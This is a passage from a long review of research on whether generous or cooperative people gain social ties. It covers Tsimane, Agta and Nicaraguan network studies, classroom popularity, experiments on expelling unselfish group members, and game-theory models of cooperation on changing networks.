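The remaining terms cover age, income, physical strength and the shape of the network. A man is e^1.52, or about 4.6, times as likely to add a man who already names him as to add an otherwise identical man who does not.

In a second kind of step, a man's status can rise or fall by one level, with probabilities that depend partly on his partners' average status. The researchers simulate both kinds of step from one survey to the next and adjust the formulas' numbers until the simulated village resembles the real one.

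The two directions of cause would produce different changes between 2009 and 2014. If status attracts ties, men who ranked high in 2009 should have gained more nominations by 2014 than lower-ranked men of similar age, with similar kin and existing ties. If ties raise status, men with high-ranking partners in 2009 should have risen in rank afterwards, even if they started near the bottom.

Von Rueden and colleagues found some evidence that other men were more likely to name a man as a helper if he had higher status, and that a man was more likely to gain status if his partners had higher status. The odds of being named were multiplied by 1.06 for each extra level of a man's own status (95% interval 1.00 to 1.13), and the odds of gaining status by 1.20 for each extra level in his partners' average status (1.01 to 1.43).

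The paper describes the effects of status as small compared with those of kinship (1.81) and reciprocity (4.59). But the figure of 1.06 is for a difference of one level on a ten-level scale. Between the lowest and highest levels, the effect is about 1.7, close to that of being close kin, though the interval runs from 1 to about 3.

Researchers could test whether helpers gain ties by using the same model with a measure of helping in place of status. The measure must not itself be a tie, so they could use hours of communal work. The ties could be friendships or help received. The first part of the model would then estimate whether people who worked more gained ties, and the second whether people with more ties went on to work more.

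The Tsimane data can't show whether helpers are more popular, because each nomination means "he helped me". High-status men gained nominations, so more men came to report receiving help from them, perhaps because they became more generous or because others turned to them more often. High-status men also named more helpers of their own (1.12 per level, 1.02 to 1.22), which is closer to being popular. But in a second village, where the researchers surveyed 89 men once, higher-status men named fewer helpers (0.95, 0.92 to 0.99).

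The model has to infer a lot from only three surveys. It assumes that each man controls who is on his list, which is more realistic for friends than for helpers, because helpers also have a say in whom they help. The surveys were five and then three years apart, and the estimates imply that each man had about 35 chances to change his list in the first interval and 12 in the second. A catastrophic flood destroyed crops in 2014, when the average number of helpers fell from 7.8 to 3.4 before recovering to 6.0. The model also has no measure of hunting skill, which could both win a man respect and give him more meat to share.

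### Good company and useful skills

Asking people whom they want to live with avoids counting help itself as a tie. In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) asked this question of 291 Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in the northern Philippines. (Daniel Smith, the first author, is not the Smith who studied the Hadza.) Each person could name up to five people. The researchers analysed 857 nominations out of a possible 6,534 between people in the same camp, across 18 camps.

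In a separate interview, people named the best storytellers in their camp, and the researchers counted anyone with more nominations than the camp average as skilled. Storytelling takes effort, and listeners can enjoy it without giving anything back, so it resembles cooperation in some ways. Agta stories also tend to praise friendship and equality. In an experimental game, people gave away more rice in camps with more nominated storytellers, though this may be because people who get on well tell more stories.

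The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of one person naming another as a preferred campmate. The estimates come from a single model that also controls for age, sex, camp size and how close together people lived.

| | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Close kin, compared with non-kin | 2.0 (1.4 to 3.0) |
| The other person named them too | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.4) |
| Skilled storyteller | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.4) |
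| Good at fishing | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.0) |
| Good at gathering tubers | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.7) |
| Good at hunting | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.7) |
| Influential in camp | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) |
| Knowledgeable about medicine | 1.1 (0.9 to 1.4) |

Storytelling skill mattered about as much as close kinship or a returned nomination. In a simpler version of the model, a given campmate had roughly a 17% chance of naming a particular person who was a skilled storyteller, and an 11% chance if that person was not.

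Existing friendships may explain part of this. People received an average of about 1.6 nominations for storytelling, so in a typical camp two nominations were enough to make someone "skilled". A close friend who named the same person in both interviews would have affected both measures, and controlling for kinship does not remove that effect.

The model also leaves out how much rice each person gave away in the game, so it doesn't test whether people like to live with generous people, only whether they like to live with good storytellers, which they do. The difference matters for models of cooperation because telling good stories takes skill, while a defector can start cooperating simply by deciding to.

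Storytellers received more rice than others in the game and had on average 0.53 more children (0.10 to 0.96). Smith and colleagues suggest that campmates reward them for their service. If so, people can become popular by benefiting the group, but perhaps only when what they offer is hard to replace. The respected Tsimane men may have been sought after for similar reasons, since they could help settle disputes and influence the village's decisions. Income had no detectable effect on ties there, unlike wealth in Melamed and colleagues' laboratory networks.

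### Help for people who already receive it

People with many ties can also attract more because they are already popular, whatever they do. Simpson (2022), in *Social Support and Network Formation in a Small-Scale Horticulturalist Population*, looked for this effect in data on all 108 adults of Arang Dak, a farming village in Nicaragua. A tie ran from one person to another if the first gave the second food, firewood, valuable items or physical help at least once a month. The giver and receiver both confirmed nearly all of the 1,485 ties. A popular person in this network is someone who receives help from many others.

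Simpson used the same kind of model as von Rueden and colleagues, controlling for kinship, distance, wealth, age, gender, ethnicity, skin tone and body mass. Simpson estimated that having ten more helpers multiplied the odds of receiving help from any further person by about 1.6 (95% interval 1.3 to 2.0).

Simpson estimated how much each of these influences contributes to a person's next decision about whom to help. Reciprocity accounted for 10.8%, existing popularity for 8.8% and blood relatedness for 2.1%. Simpson concludes that kinship and reciprocity matter much less than the structure of the network. This is true of the nine structural terms combined, which add up to about 60%. The largest of them, the tendency to help people whom one's own beneficiaries also help, accounted for 14.9%. These percentages depend on how many terms the model includes, and in a smaller version, popularity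 and reciprocity contributed almost equally.

Simpson also estimated that, all else equal, someone who helped ten more people had about 35% lower odds of receiving help from any particular villager (14 to 51%). But the odds that one villager helped another were about nine times as high if the second already helped the first. So a generous villager could expect help from the people they had helped, but no extra help from the rest of the village.

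Simpson suggests that villagers may be responding to need. Somebody who receives help from many people and gives to few may be short of food or money, and others may notice this. If so, the most popular people in this network are the neediest. However, wealth had no clear effect on who received help, so this need would have to be something that the value of a household's possessions doesn't measure.

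The data come from a single year, and Simpson's model assumes that the network was roughly stable, so it can't show that anyone gained helpers because they already had some. In repeated surveys of the Tsimane, a man who already named many helpers was less likely to add another.

### Popular with one partner or with everybody

If people mostly help those who help them, a generous person may be a favourite of a few partners without being popular in general. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) distinguish the two in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*. They recorded which Agta households gave each other food in six camps, then measured how much of the variation came from some households giving more, some receiving more, and some pairs sharing more with each other than their general habits would predict.

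In three camps, households tended to return each other's food. Differences between particular pairs of households accounted for 80 to 96% of the variation there, and differences in how much households received overall accounted for only 3 to 6%. Hardly any household was favoured by the whole camp, so generosity could not have made households popular across the camp. In the other three camps, differences in how much households received overall accounted for 16 to 55%. But membership of those camps changed more often, and Smith and colleagues think people there may have obtained food by demanding it, so households that received a lot may have asked more insistently.

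The reindeer herders fall between these extremes. Particular relationships accounted for about 55% of the variation in whom they named as cooperation partners, and differences in how often people were named by others accounted for about 12%. The importance of kinship also varies between communities. In the Andean community, where three quarters of the households had at most one related household nearby, Lyle found no relationship between a household's number of kin and its number of helpers. Living close to others made more difference to how many helpers a household had.

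General reputations seem to matter in some places. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* reports on games played by 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Players could give money to particular neighbours, take it from them or pay to punish them. People with a reputation for generosity received more.

But *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* also describes several exceptions. In two of the communities, the people many neighbours rated as generous were also rated as selfish by many others, so they can't have appealed equally to everyone. People with a reputation for selfishness were slightly more likely to receive gifts, probably because the poorest villagers seemed selfish when they had little to give, and others gave to them because they were in need.

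In the lowland community, players also punished people more if many others considered them generous. Some of these people may have been wealthy villagers whom one part of the community saw as generous and another as selfish. In their review *No good deed goes unpunished*, Raihani and Power (2021) propose that generosity is most likely to backfire when observers suspect a selfish motive or think the generous act harms them.

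## Generous people who are not popular: school classes and group expulsion

In school classes, helpful pupils tend to be well liked, but the pupils whom their classmates consider popular are often others. In small laboratory groups, students have wanted to remove a member who gave a lot and took little, even though that member was earning them points.

### Being liked and being considered popular

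Psychologists usually measure a pupil's standing by asking classmates to name people. They may ask whom each pupil likes most and whom each likes least, then subtract the second count from the first. Or they may ask which classmates are popular. Answers to that question describe a classmate's position in the class rather than the pupil's own preference, so pupils may name someone they don't like at all.

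Suppose 20 classmates answer both questions. Ten like Anna most and none like her least, so her liking score is 10. Eight like Ben most and seven like him least, so his score is 1. But 15 classmates consider Ben popular, and only one considers Anna popular.

Parkhurst and Hopmeyer, in *Sociometric Popularity and Peer-Perceived Popularity*, compared how well liked 727 American seventh and eighth graders (mostly aged 12 to 14) were with how popular their peers considered them. Most of the well-liked pupils were not considered highly popular, and most of those considered popular were not especially well liked. Being considered popular was also more closely related to dominance than being liked was.

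Helpful pupils tend to be both well liked and seen as popular. But pupils seen as popular are more likely than well-liked pupils to have a reputation for fighting, spreading rumours and leaving people out. Kindness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high status in a class, though a kind pupil without that status can still have many friends. Liking is the more relevant measure of whether cooperators attract ties, because it records whom people would choose for themselves.

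Liking and status become distinguishable around adolescence. In Behavioral Scientist's *Status Check*, a popularity researcher explains that children who have not reached pre-adolescence, when asked what popularity is, talk about the kids they like most. A nine-year-old and a 14-year-old therefore understand the question "Who is popular?" differently. If kindness predicts the answers less well among older pupils, they may like kind classmates as much as ever but be naming those with high status.

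Researchers have not always distinguished between liking and status. Cillessen and Marks (2011) write that for about 75 years studies have called the children at the top of a class ranking "popular", and that there are several ways to produce such a ranking. An older finding about "popular children" may therefore concern either liking or status.

Even a correlation between being helpful and being liked is hard to interpret, because researchers often ask classmates who is helpful. As with the Hadza rankings, pupils may name their friends because they are friends. A single survey also can't show whether helpful pupils gained friends or pupils became more like the friends they already had.

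### Friends and coins in a university class

Measuring generosity with money avoids the problem of biased classmates. Brañas-Garza, Cobo-Reyes and colleagues did this with a class of undergraduates and found that the better-integrated students gave more (*Altruism and social integration*, 2010). Their 2006 working paper, *Altruism in the (Social) Network*, describes the experiment in detail.

In January 2006, 77 first-year economics students in Granada named friends in their class who might benefit later in the experiment. Only one friend from each list, picked at random, could benefit, so a longer list reduced each friend's chances. The students named 2.7 friends on average, and about half of the nominations were mutual. Each student then received ten 50-cent coins and decided how many to give to an anonymous classmate. Some students knew that the recipient would be a friend they had named,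 and others knew that the recipient would not be. Half of those giving to a non-friend also read that the recipient would "rely on them".

The researchers measured integration by betweenness, which is high for a student who lies on many of the shortest chains of friendship connecting other students. They compared the 24 students with the highest betweenness to the 29 who had none. After they adjusted for friendship and the wording of the instructions, the high-betweenness students gave more. The difference was about 60% as large as the effect of giving to a friend (0.52 against 0.84 on the model's scale), but the estimate was imprecise (p = 0.076, 95% interval about −0.06 to 1.09). The working paper calls the results conclusive, which is too strong. The published article also reports that students with more reciprocated friendships gave more.

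Neither measure is quite the same as popularity. A student with only two friends can have high betweenness if those friends belong to groups that nobody else connects. A friendship counts as reciprocated only if both students name each other, so a student who is named by ten classmates but names nobody has no reciprocated friendships. Five students in Granada named nobody. The relationship may partly reflect generous students naming more friends, rather than being named by more people. Apicella and colleagues counted the nominations people received and found no advantage for the Hadza who gave more honey.

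Brañas-Garza and colleagues do not establish whether central students give more because of their position or hold that position because they are generous. The students named their friends before they gave, but both the friendships and the generosity could already have been years old.

### As unwelcome as a greedy member

Neither the pupils nor the students in Granada showed any dislike of generous people. Parks and Stone (2010) did find such dislike in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*. According to Live Science's *Moochers and Do-Gooders Both Shunned, Study Finds*, they originally wanted to know whether groups tolerate people who contribute little but also take little.

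Each of 104 college students was told that they were playing with four others through a computer, but the computer played all four. Three made consistently moderate choices, while the fourth usually made more extreme ones. In each round, every player received ten points and decided how many to put into a shared bank. The bank doubled, and each player could then take out up to a quarter of it. Whatever remained doubled again before the next round. At the end, the points became tickets in a lottery for food coupons.

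The students then rated, on a nine-point scale, how much they would like each member to remain if the task continued (Kim 2019, *Different Reactions to Deviant Group Members in the Public Goods Dilemma*). They were indifferent to members who took about as much as they put in. As expected, they wanted to be rid of a member who put in little and took a lot. But they were no keener to keep a member who put in a lot and took little. WSU News, from Parks's university, reports that a majority would not want to work with the unselfish member again.

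The students stood to gain from that member. Each extra point in the bank became two, which raised each person's withdrawal limit by half a point. Someone who put in all ten points instead of five therefore raised everyone's limit by 2.5 points, and then left most of the bank for the others.

Parks and Stone repeated the experiment twice and found the same thing. These repetitions also ruled out two explanations, that the students thought the generous member was confused or that they found the member unpredictable. In a fourth study, they asked students for their reasons. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were about unflattering comparisons, such as "He makes us all look bad". About a third were about the generous member not doing what everyone else did, and some of these students said they would not have minded if another member had been equally generous. A few suspected that the generous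 member would start taking more later.

If people dislike a generous person because they fear the comparison, the resentment should come from those whose own generosity is also visible, and outsiders should not object. If they dislike the person for behaving unusually, outsiders may object too, but the objection should disappear once generosity is common.

### Rivals and onlookers

Pleasant and Barclay, in *Why hate the good guy?* (2018), tested whether competition provokes attacks on generous people. Participants contributed to a common fund and could punish each other. In one condition, an observer watched the contributions and could then choose one player as a partner for a later game that depended on trust. In The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, they report that the most cooperative players received five times as much punishment in this condition as when nobody was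 choosing a partner. The punishment made the best cooperators give less.

This is good evidence that cooperating can hurt the cooperator when people compete for partners, but not that those who choose partners dislike cooperators. The low contributors' attacks make most sense if they expected the observer to prefer generous players and wanted to hold those players back.

Uninvolved people seem less hostile to generous people. Raihani and Power cite an experiment in which outsiders who could not contribute to the common fund rarely punished its most generous contributors. Kim describes a study in which eight- to ten-year-olds thought less well of a generous child when they had to compare themselves with that child.

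Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) doubt that punishment of generous players expresses much dislike. In an experiment with several stages of punishment, they found no sign in the first stage that players punished people more cooperative than themselves. They infer that such punishment in ordinary experiments is mostly "pre-emptive retaliation", in which low contributors expect generous players to punish them and so punish first. But this can't easily explain the fivefold difference, because Pleasant and Barclay found that differences in how much players punished low contributors did not account for it.

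Generous people can also be unpopular because others dislike unusual behaviour. Kawamura and Kusumi (2020), in *Altruism does not always lead to a good reputation*, asked young Japanese adults about a lottery winner who had 10,000 yen (about $100) to divide with a stranger. The respondents had no reputation at stake. Of the 467 who understood the rules, 89% said they could most easily become friends with someone who split the money equally. Only 5% chose someone who gave it all away, and 7% someone who kept it all.

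People could pick only one of the three, so those percentages make the most generous person look as unpopular as the most selfish one. When they rated each person separately, they liked the one who gave everything away somewhat less than the equal sharer (by 0.59 standard deviations), but much more than the one who kept everything (by 0.95). They respected the most generous person and the equal sharer about equally. These ratings suggest that people choosing friends from a group without equal sharers would favour the generous person.

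Kawamura and Kusumi later compared Japanese and American respondents, and concluded that people like generous individuals less only in cultures with little tolerance for unusual behaviour, such as Japan's. The students in Parks and Stone's study were American, so fear of comparison probably mattered more to them.

But Parks and Stone's groups may have been less tolerant than American groups usually are. Irwin and Horne's *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment* reports a laboratory experiment in which people were more willing to punish an unusually generous member if there was a clear pattern in what the others gave. A clear pattern did not increase the punishment of free-riders. Parks and Stone had created such a pattern by including three members who always chose moderately, and the generous member stood out against it.

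### A generous member who helps the group win

Kim suspected that people would welcome a very generous member if their group had rivals. In the experiment, 67 students at an American university each played ten rounds in a group of five that competed with another group of five. The other nine players were again fictitious. Every player received ten points per round and decided how many to contribute. The group that contributed more won both groups' contributions and divided them equally among its members.

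Most of the fictitious players contributed about six points on average, though their contributions varied widely from round to round. A very generous one contributed 9.5 and a very selfish one 1.5. The student's own group contained one or both of these two, depending on the condition.

| | One very generous member | One very selfish member | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds won, out of ten | 7.1 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
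| Student's average earnings, in points | 129 | 65 | 95 |
| Students who wanted somebody removed | 4 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 19 of 23 |

A student who kept all the points would have had at least 100. On average, students did better than that with the generous member in the group and much worse with the selfish one. Everyone who wanted to remove somebody from a group with a selfish member named that member. In groups with both, students could name only one person, so we can't tell from their answers whether they also wanted the generous member to go. But in groups with a generous member but no selfish one, Kim detected no wish to expel the generous member.

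Kim concludes that people judge an unusual member by how useful that member is. Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because the generous member in Parks and Stone's game was useful too. Competition between groups may explain the different results, but Kim did not run the same game without a rival group, and the two studies differed in several other ways. Contributions in Kim's game varied so much that there was no clear standard to break. Kim also asked students whether they wanted to remove somebody, whereas Parks and Stone asked theirs to rate every member.

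The students may also have hardly noticed how generous one member was, and so never made the comparison that might have led them to resent that member. They saw what each member contributed, but when they explained why they wanted to keep everyone, they praised the teamwork and the results, and none of them credited the generous member.

The students in these groups also reduced their own contributions, from 7.1 points in the first five rounds to 6.0 in the last five. Kim suspects that they were taking advantage of the generous member. If so, one reason to keep that person was that the others could contribute less. Similarly, a defector in the donation game gains more from a tie to a cooperator than another cooperator does.

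### Wanting someone gone and cutting a tie

Raihani and Power write that players in Parks and Stone's experiment could vote to evict a member after each round, but by Kim's account the students only rated how much they would like each person to stay. A low rating removed nobody, and the rater lost nothing by giving it. But people who cut a tie to a cooperator usually lose something. In Wang and colleagues' games, a player who did so gave up 4 points a round if they cooperated themselves and 7 if they defected. Many people who find a generous partner irritating might keep the tie rather than lose those points.

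Punishing someone is also different from refusing to deal with them. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* describes traditional punishment as imposing a cost on someone to change their behavior. Pleasant and Barclay's low contributors fit that description, since they wanted their rivals to give less. But they profited from those rivals' contributions, and the experiment does not show that they would have refused to deal with them.

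In experiments where people could actually exclude others, they have usually done so because of selfishness. Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) found that players used gossip to choose cooperative partners and exclude those who had behaved selfishly. Questionnaires can give similar results. *Low Altruism as a Cause of Ostracism* reports two experiments in which people were more inclined to ostracise someone described as less altruistic. In a survey for the same article, less altruistic people also reported being ostracised more often in daily life.

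But most of the experiments on changing networks could not have detected a penalty for extreme generosity. In the games run by Rand, Shirado, Wang and their colleagues, players either cooperated or defected, so no cooperator could be more generous than another in a given round. Those experiments compared people who help with people who don't, whereas Parks and Stone compared a very generous person with moderate ones. Both results can hold if popularity rises as people begin to cooperate, then levels off or falls as they give more than others.

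There is some evidence that approval levels off as generosity increases. According to Raihani and Power, people think badly of someone who breaks a promise, but exceeding a promise earns no more approval than keeping it. They also report that disapproval grows as acts become more selfish, but approval does not grow in the same way as acts become more generous. People who give unusually large sums online are more likely to hide their name or the amount, perhaps because they sense this. Hiding a gift in this way prevents it from provoking resentment or attracting strangers.

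To find out whether popularity falls among the most generous people, researchers need to study real ties and let people choose how much to give. Melamed and colleagues' experiment on inequality did both, but the average effect of generosity on players' choices could hide a drop among the few most generous.

The best sign of such a drop in actual ties is that Wardil and Hauert's students tended to stop giving to partners who were more generous than they were. They may have felt that these partners made them look bad, as Parks and Stone's students did, but most of these partners were also richer, which could also explain it.

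## Models in which ties to defectors break sooner

Most models of cooperation on changing networks have no equivalent of Parks and Stone's unusually generous group member, because players can only cooperate or defect. Modellers work out what happens to cooperation when ties to defectors break sooner. Later work has built on two models from 2006. In the first, ties form and break at fixed rates, which makes the model simple enough to solve by hand. In the second, partners who disagree about a tie compete over it, and the results come from simulations.

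### How many ties exist at any time

In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak give each player a propensity to form ties, which can differ between cooperators and defectors. Two players without a tie form one at a rate equal to the product of their propensities. Ties break at one rate between two cooperators, another between a cooperator and a defector, and a third between two defectors.

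Suppose there are N possible pairs of one kind and X of them currently have a tie. If ties form at rate f and break at rate g, then f(N − X) ties form and gX ties break per unit of time. The number of ties stops changing when the two are equal:

f(N − X) = gX, so X/N = f/(f + g)

The share of possible ties that exist therefore equals the formation rate divided by the sum of the formation and breaking rates. This share stays constant even as individual ties form and break.

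For example, let every pair form ties at a rate of 0.12, and let ties break at a rate of 0.03 between two cooperators and 0.28 in a mixed pair. Two cooperators are then tied with probability 0.12/0.15 = 0.8, and a cooperator and a defector with probability 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. (These numbers are only an illustration and don't come from Pacheco and colleagues.)

### From a dilemma to a coordination game

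Players also sometimes change strategy. Two players drawn at random from the whole population compare total earnings, and one may copy the other. The higher earner is more likely to be copied.

If ties settle much faster than players change strategy, a player's earnings depend only on these shares. A cooperator is tied to 80% of the other cooperators, so on average earns 80% of the usual payoff from each. We can then ignore the network and treat everyone as playing with everyone else, with each payoff multiplied by the share of pairs of that type that are tied. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs change as follows.

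| | Payoff from one tie | Average payoff per possible partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with a cooperator | 2 | 1.6 |
| Cooperator with a defector | −1 | −0.3 |
| Defector with a cooperator | 3 | 0.9 |
| Defector with a defector | 0 | 0 |

Within a tie, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating. Once we account for the missing ties, a cooperator gets more than a defector from the cooperators in the population (1.6 against 0.9), but still less from the defectors (−0.3 against 0). This is a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do.

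If a share x of a large population cooperates, a cooperator earns 1.6x − 0.3(1 − x) per possible partner and a defector earns 0.9x. These payoffs are equal at x = 0.3. When 40% of people cooperate, cooperators earn 0.46 and defectors 0.36, so cooperation tends to spread. When 20% cooperate, cooperators earn 0.08 and defectors 0.18, so cooperation tends to die out.

The same steps give a general threshold. Let s be the probability that two cooperators are tied, and q the cross-tie ratio, so that a mixed pair is tied with probability qs. Cooperators earn more than defectors when

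sx(b − c) − qs(1 − x)c > qsxb

The s cancels, so it makes no difference to the threshold whether the network is dense or sparse. Rearranging gives

x > qc / [(1 − q)(b − c)]

In the example, q is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the formula again gives 30%. Pacheco and colleagues stated this threshold in terms of 1 − q, their measure of how much cooperators favour ties with each other.

The threshold is below 100% only if 1 − q is greater than c/b. Pacheco and colleagues point out that this condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, under which helping relatives can evolve if the relatedness between helper and recipient exceeds c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, q must be below two thirds. With b twice c, as in many of the experiments, q must be below one half, but the estimate from Shirado and colleagues' offers was about 0.82.

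Even when q is low enough, the model doesn't explain how cooperation starts. A few cooperators among many defectors earn less than the defectors, so cooperation can spread only if something else has already raised it above the threshold. This matters less for explaining the experiments, where around half or more of the players often cooperated from the beginning.

### Ties that are too easy to replace

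In the example, ties to defectors break more than nine times as fast as ties between cooperators, yet mixed pairs are tied 30% of the time because the same two people can form a new tie after one breaks. If everyone formed ties ten times as fast and the breaking rates stayed the same, mixed pairs would be tied 81% of the time and pairs of cooperators 98%. The cross-tie ratio would rise to 0.83, and defectors would earn more than cooperators no matter how many people cooperated.

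A cooperator gains little by leaving defectors quickly if new ties to them form almost as quickly, so breaking rates alone don't determine the threshold for cooperation. Pacheco and colleagues consider a version in which a tie lasts in proportion to the two partners' average payoff, so a mixed tie lasts half as long as a tie between cooperators. Even so, if two cooperators are tied to each other 80% of the time, a cooperator and a defector are tied 67% of the time, and cooperation can win only if b is more than six times c.

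In Pacheco and colleagues' simulations, cooperators and defectors form ties equally readily, and the cooperators' whole advantage comes from differences in how quickly ties break. The model also allows one type to form ties more readily, but this would reflect how eager that type is for ties with anybody. Bara and colleagues note that no player in the model is biased towards befriending cooperators, contrary to what experimenters have found. The model is therefore about how long cooperators' ties last, and has little to do with cooperators receiving more offers of ties because they cooperate.

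It doesn't require cooperators to have more ties than defectors, either. Two defectors gain nothing from a tie in the donation game, so the number of such ties does not affect the threshold. Suppose that 35% of 1,000 people cooperate, and that two cooperators are tied with probability 0.8, as are two defectors. Each defector then has about 625 ties and each cooperator only about 475, but cooperators earn more because they have more ties to cooperators than defectors do.

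The result depends on players comparing their total earnings. A single defector in a population of cooperators earns 3 per tie, while the cooperators earn 2. The defector earns less in total only because he has ties to 30% of the population and they have ties to 80%. If players compared their average earnings per tie, the defector would seem more successful and others would copy him. Cooperation may still survive under other rules for changing ties. In *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, Yoshino and Masuda (2010) found that it can evolve even with normalised payoffs in a model based on Pacheco and colleagues'.

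### When partners disagree about a tie

*Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) specifies who ends a tie and whether the other person can prevent it, which a breaking rate alone does not. In its model, cooperators and defectors alike are satisfied with partners who cooperate and dissatisfied with partners who defect, because both earn more from cooperators.

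If both partners cooperate, the tie stays. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator wants to leave and the defector wants to keep the tie. The outcome is random, but the partner with the higher total earnings is more likely to prevail. If the cooperator prevails, it replaces the defector with a random neighbour of the defector, who cannot refuse the new tie. If both defect, both want to leave, and the same kind of draw decides which of them keeps the tie and moves it to one of the other's neighbours.

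The cooperator doesn't know whether the new partner will cooperate. Santos and colleagues argue that a defector's neighbour is still a good choice, partly because defectors look for cooperators too, and partly because people are likely to meet the friends of their friends. The behavioural assumption is mainly about breaking ties, because a new tie forms only when an old one is broken, and the player doesn't judge the new partner.

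Settling disputes by earnings favours defectors only slightly. In the main simulations, 1,000 players have an average of 30 ties each, half of the players cooperate at the start, and b is twice c. With c = 1, a cooperator with 15 cooperating and 15 defecting neighbours earns nothing, and a defector with the same neighbours earns 30. Under Santos and colleagues' formula, the cooperator still wins 46% of disputes. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, the cooperator in a pair had a 50% chance of getting to decide.

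Unlike defectors in the online experiments, a defector who loses a dispute can't immediately restore the tie. But he can't become isolated, because nobody in the model can lose their last tie. The total number of ties stays the same, so every tie a defector loses goes to somebody else.

Players also copy each other, and here a player compares earnings with a random neighbour instead of with a random member of the population. Each step of the simulation gives either one tie or one player's strategy a chance to change, and W is the ratio of tie steps to strategy steps. Cooperation disappeared when W was zero, and cooperators eliminated the defectors when W was about 4 or higher. On a fixed network with 30 ties per player, by contrast, selection favours a single cooperator only if b is more than 30 times c, according to an earlier rule of thumb.

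Santos and colleagues also recorded the largest number of ties held by any player. This number peaked near the critical value of W, where only a few cooperators survived and many players moved their ties to them. At higher values of W, players had more cooperators to choose from, and ties became more evenly spread.

### How fast ties have to change

Players can reach a W of 4 without changing partners constantly. If 1,000 players have 30 ties each, they share 15,000 ties. In the time that each player has on average one chance to change strategy, there are 4,000 chances to change a tie, or about one for every four ties. This is close to the rate in Rand and colleagues' quick condition, where 30% of pairs came up for a decision each round.

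The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the critical value depends on other assumptions. It rises with the number of ties per player, since there are more ties to move, and with how strongly players respond to differences in earnings. In the main simulations they respond so weakly that a cooperator who compares himself with a defector earning 30 more copies the defector only 54% of the time. People who reliably copied higher earners would need to change their ties faster for cooperation to survive.

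In Pacheco and colleagues' model, ties don't have to change faster than strategies at all. They simulated 100 players, half of them cooperators, starting from a network in which everyone had a tie to everyone else. The outcome moved away from the prediction for fast-changing ties only when strategies changed between about ten and a hundred times as fast as ties. (The text gives the ratio this way. The caption of the accompanying figure has it the other way round, which fits less well with their statement that the prediction holds much more widely than they expected.)

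Neither of these models predicts the decline in cooperation that Shirado and colleagues saw when ties changed fastest. In Pacheco and colleagues' model, speeding up the formation and breaking of ties together leaves the settled shares unchanged and only brings the network closer to them. Shirado and colleagues think their cooperators became discouraged or retaliated when they kept losing points to the same returning defector, but players in these models only copy whoever earns more.

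Bara and colleagues argue that the conflicting claims about speed can all be correct under different assumptions. Their own model reproduced both a threshold speed and a middle range of speeds at which defection did best. They suspect that many such effects arise because games end after a limited number of rounds. They also say that Wang and colleagues found no minimum speed because they tested too narrow a range of speeds. That is possible, but the two kinds of study also measure different things. Santos and colleagues ran simulations for up to 100 million generations to see which strategy took over, while Wang and colleagues' games lasted 12 rounds.

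More recently, *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan et al., 2025) simulated players who, instead of imitating others, learn from their own rewards whether to cooperate and which partners to choose. The players could reach full cooperation without built-in rules of thumb, and the outcome again depended fundamentally on how quickly they changed strategies compared with how quickly they changed partners.

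Changing networks can also help cooperation when nobody chooses partners. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) analyses networks that change regardless of how anyone behaves. In one example, half of the players all have ties to each other, and the other half have ties only to one central player. From time to time the two halves swap structures. If the network stayed fixed in either form, selection would favour defection however large the benefit of cooperating. When the forms alternate, selection favours cooperation once b exceeds about seven times c, meaning that a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

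This calculation applies when payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy, and to networks with a particular shape. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, players whose networks were reshuffled at random cooperated less and less. Still, a modeller who finds more cooperation on a changing network than on a fixed one can't assume that partner choice caused the whole difference. The comparison should also include a network that changes just as often but without regard to behaviour.

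### Cooperating by degrees

In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026), players can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1. The strength of each tie immediately settles at the average of the two partners' levels of cooperation, which is a graded form of the extreme popularity rule. A player can therefore strengthen ties by cooperating a little more, whereas a player who can only cooperate or defect has to give up defecting altogether to gain a cooperator's ties. A full cooperator and a full defector have a tie of strength one half, so q = 1/2.

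At that value, the general threshold becomes c/(b − c). The same expression appears in Russell and colleagues' analysis of a population that starts with only full cooperators and full defectors. They prove that average cooperation never falls if b is at least 3c and the initial share of cooperators is between c/(b − c) and 1 − c/(b − c). If b = 5 and c = 1, that range is 25% to 75%.

The condition on b is stricter than in the model with two types, where q = 1/2 requires only that b exceed 2c. If everyone cooperates at the same level m and one player cooperates slightly more, each unit of increase strengthens that player's ties by half a unit, which adds (b − c)m/2 per partner to the player's payoff. But giving more through the existing ties subtracts cm per partner. The net gain is (b − 3c)m/2, which is positive only if b exceeds 3c. When b is between 2c and 3c, full cooperators can do better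 than full defectors, but a player can do better still by cooperating slightly less than everyone else. Small reductions in cooperation lose the player few ties, so partner choice is worse at preventing them than at preventing full defection.

Russell and colleagues also show that popularity can spread cooperation even when players ignore earnings and just move towards the behaviour of the people they interact with. A population that starts with 30% full cooperators then ends up with everyone cooperating at a level of about 0.44. Defectors have no ties to each other at the start, so they can imitate only cooperators. This effect can't occur in Pacheco and colleagues' model, where players compare themselves with random members of the population.

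Without random variation, players can't become more cooperative than the most cooperative player was at the start. Russell and colleagues therefore added small random changes in behaviour. In a simulation with 11 players, b = 4 and c = 1, the players first came to behave alike and then drifted towards cooperation. On a network where everyone had equally strong ties, they drifted towards defection.

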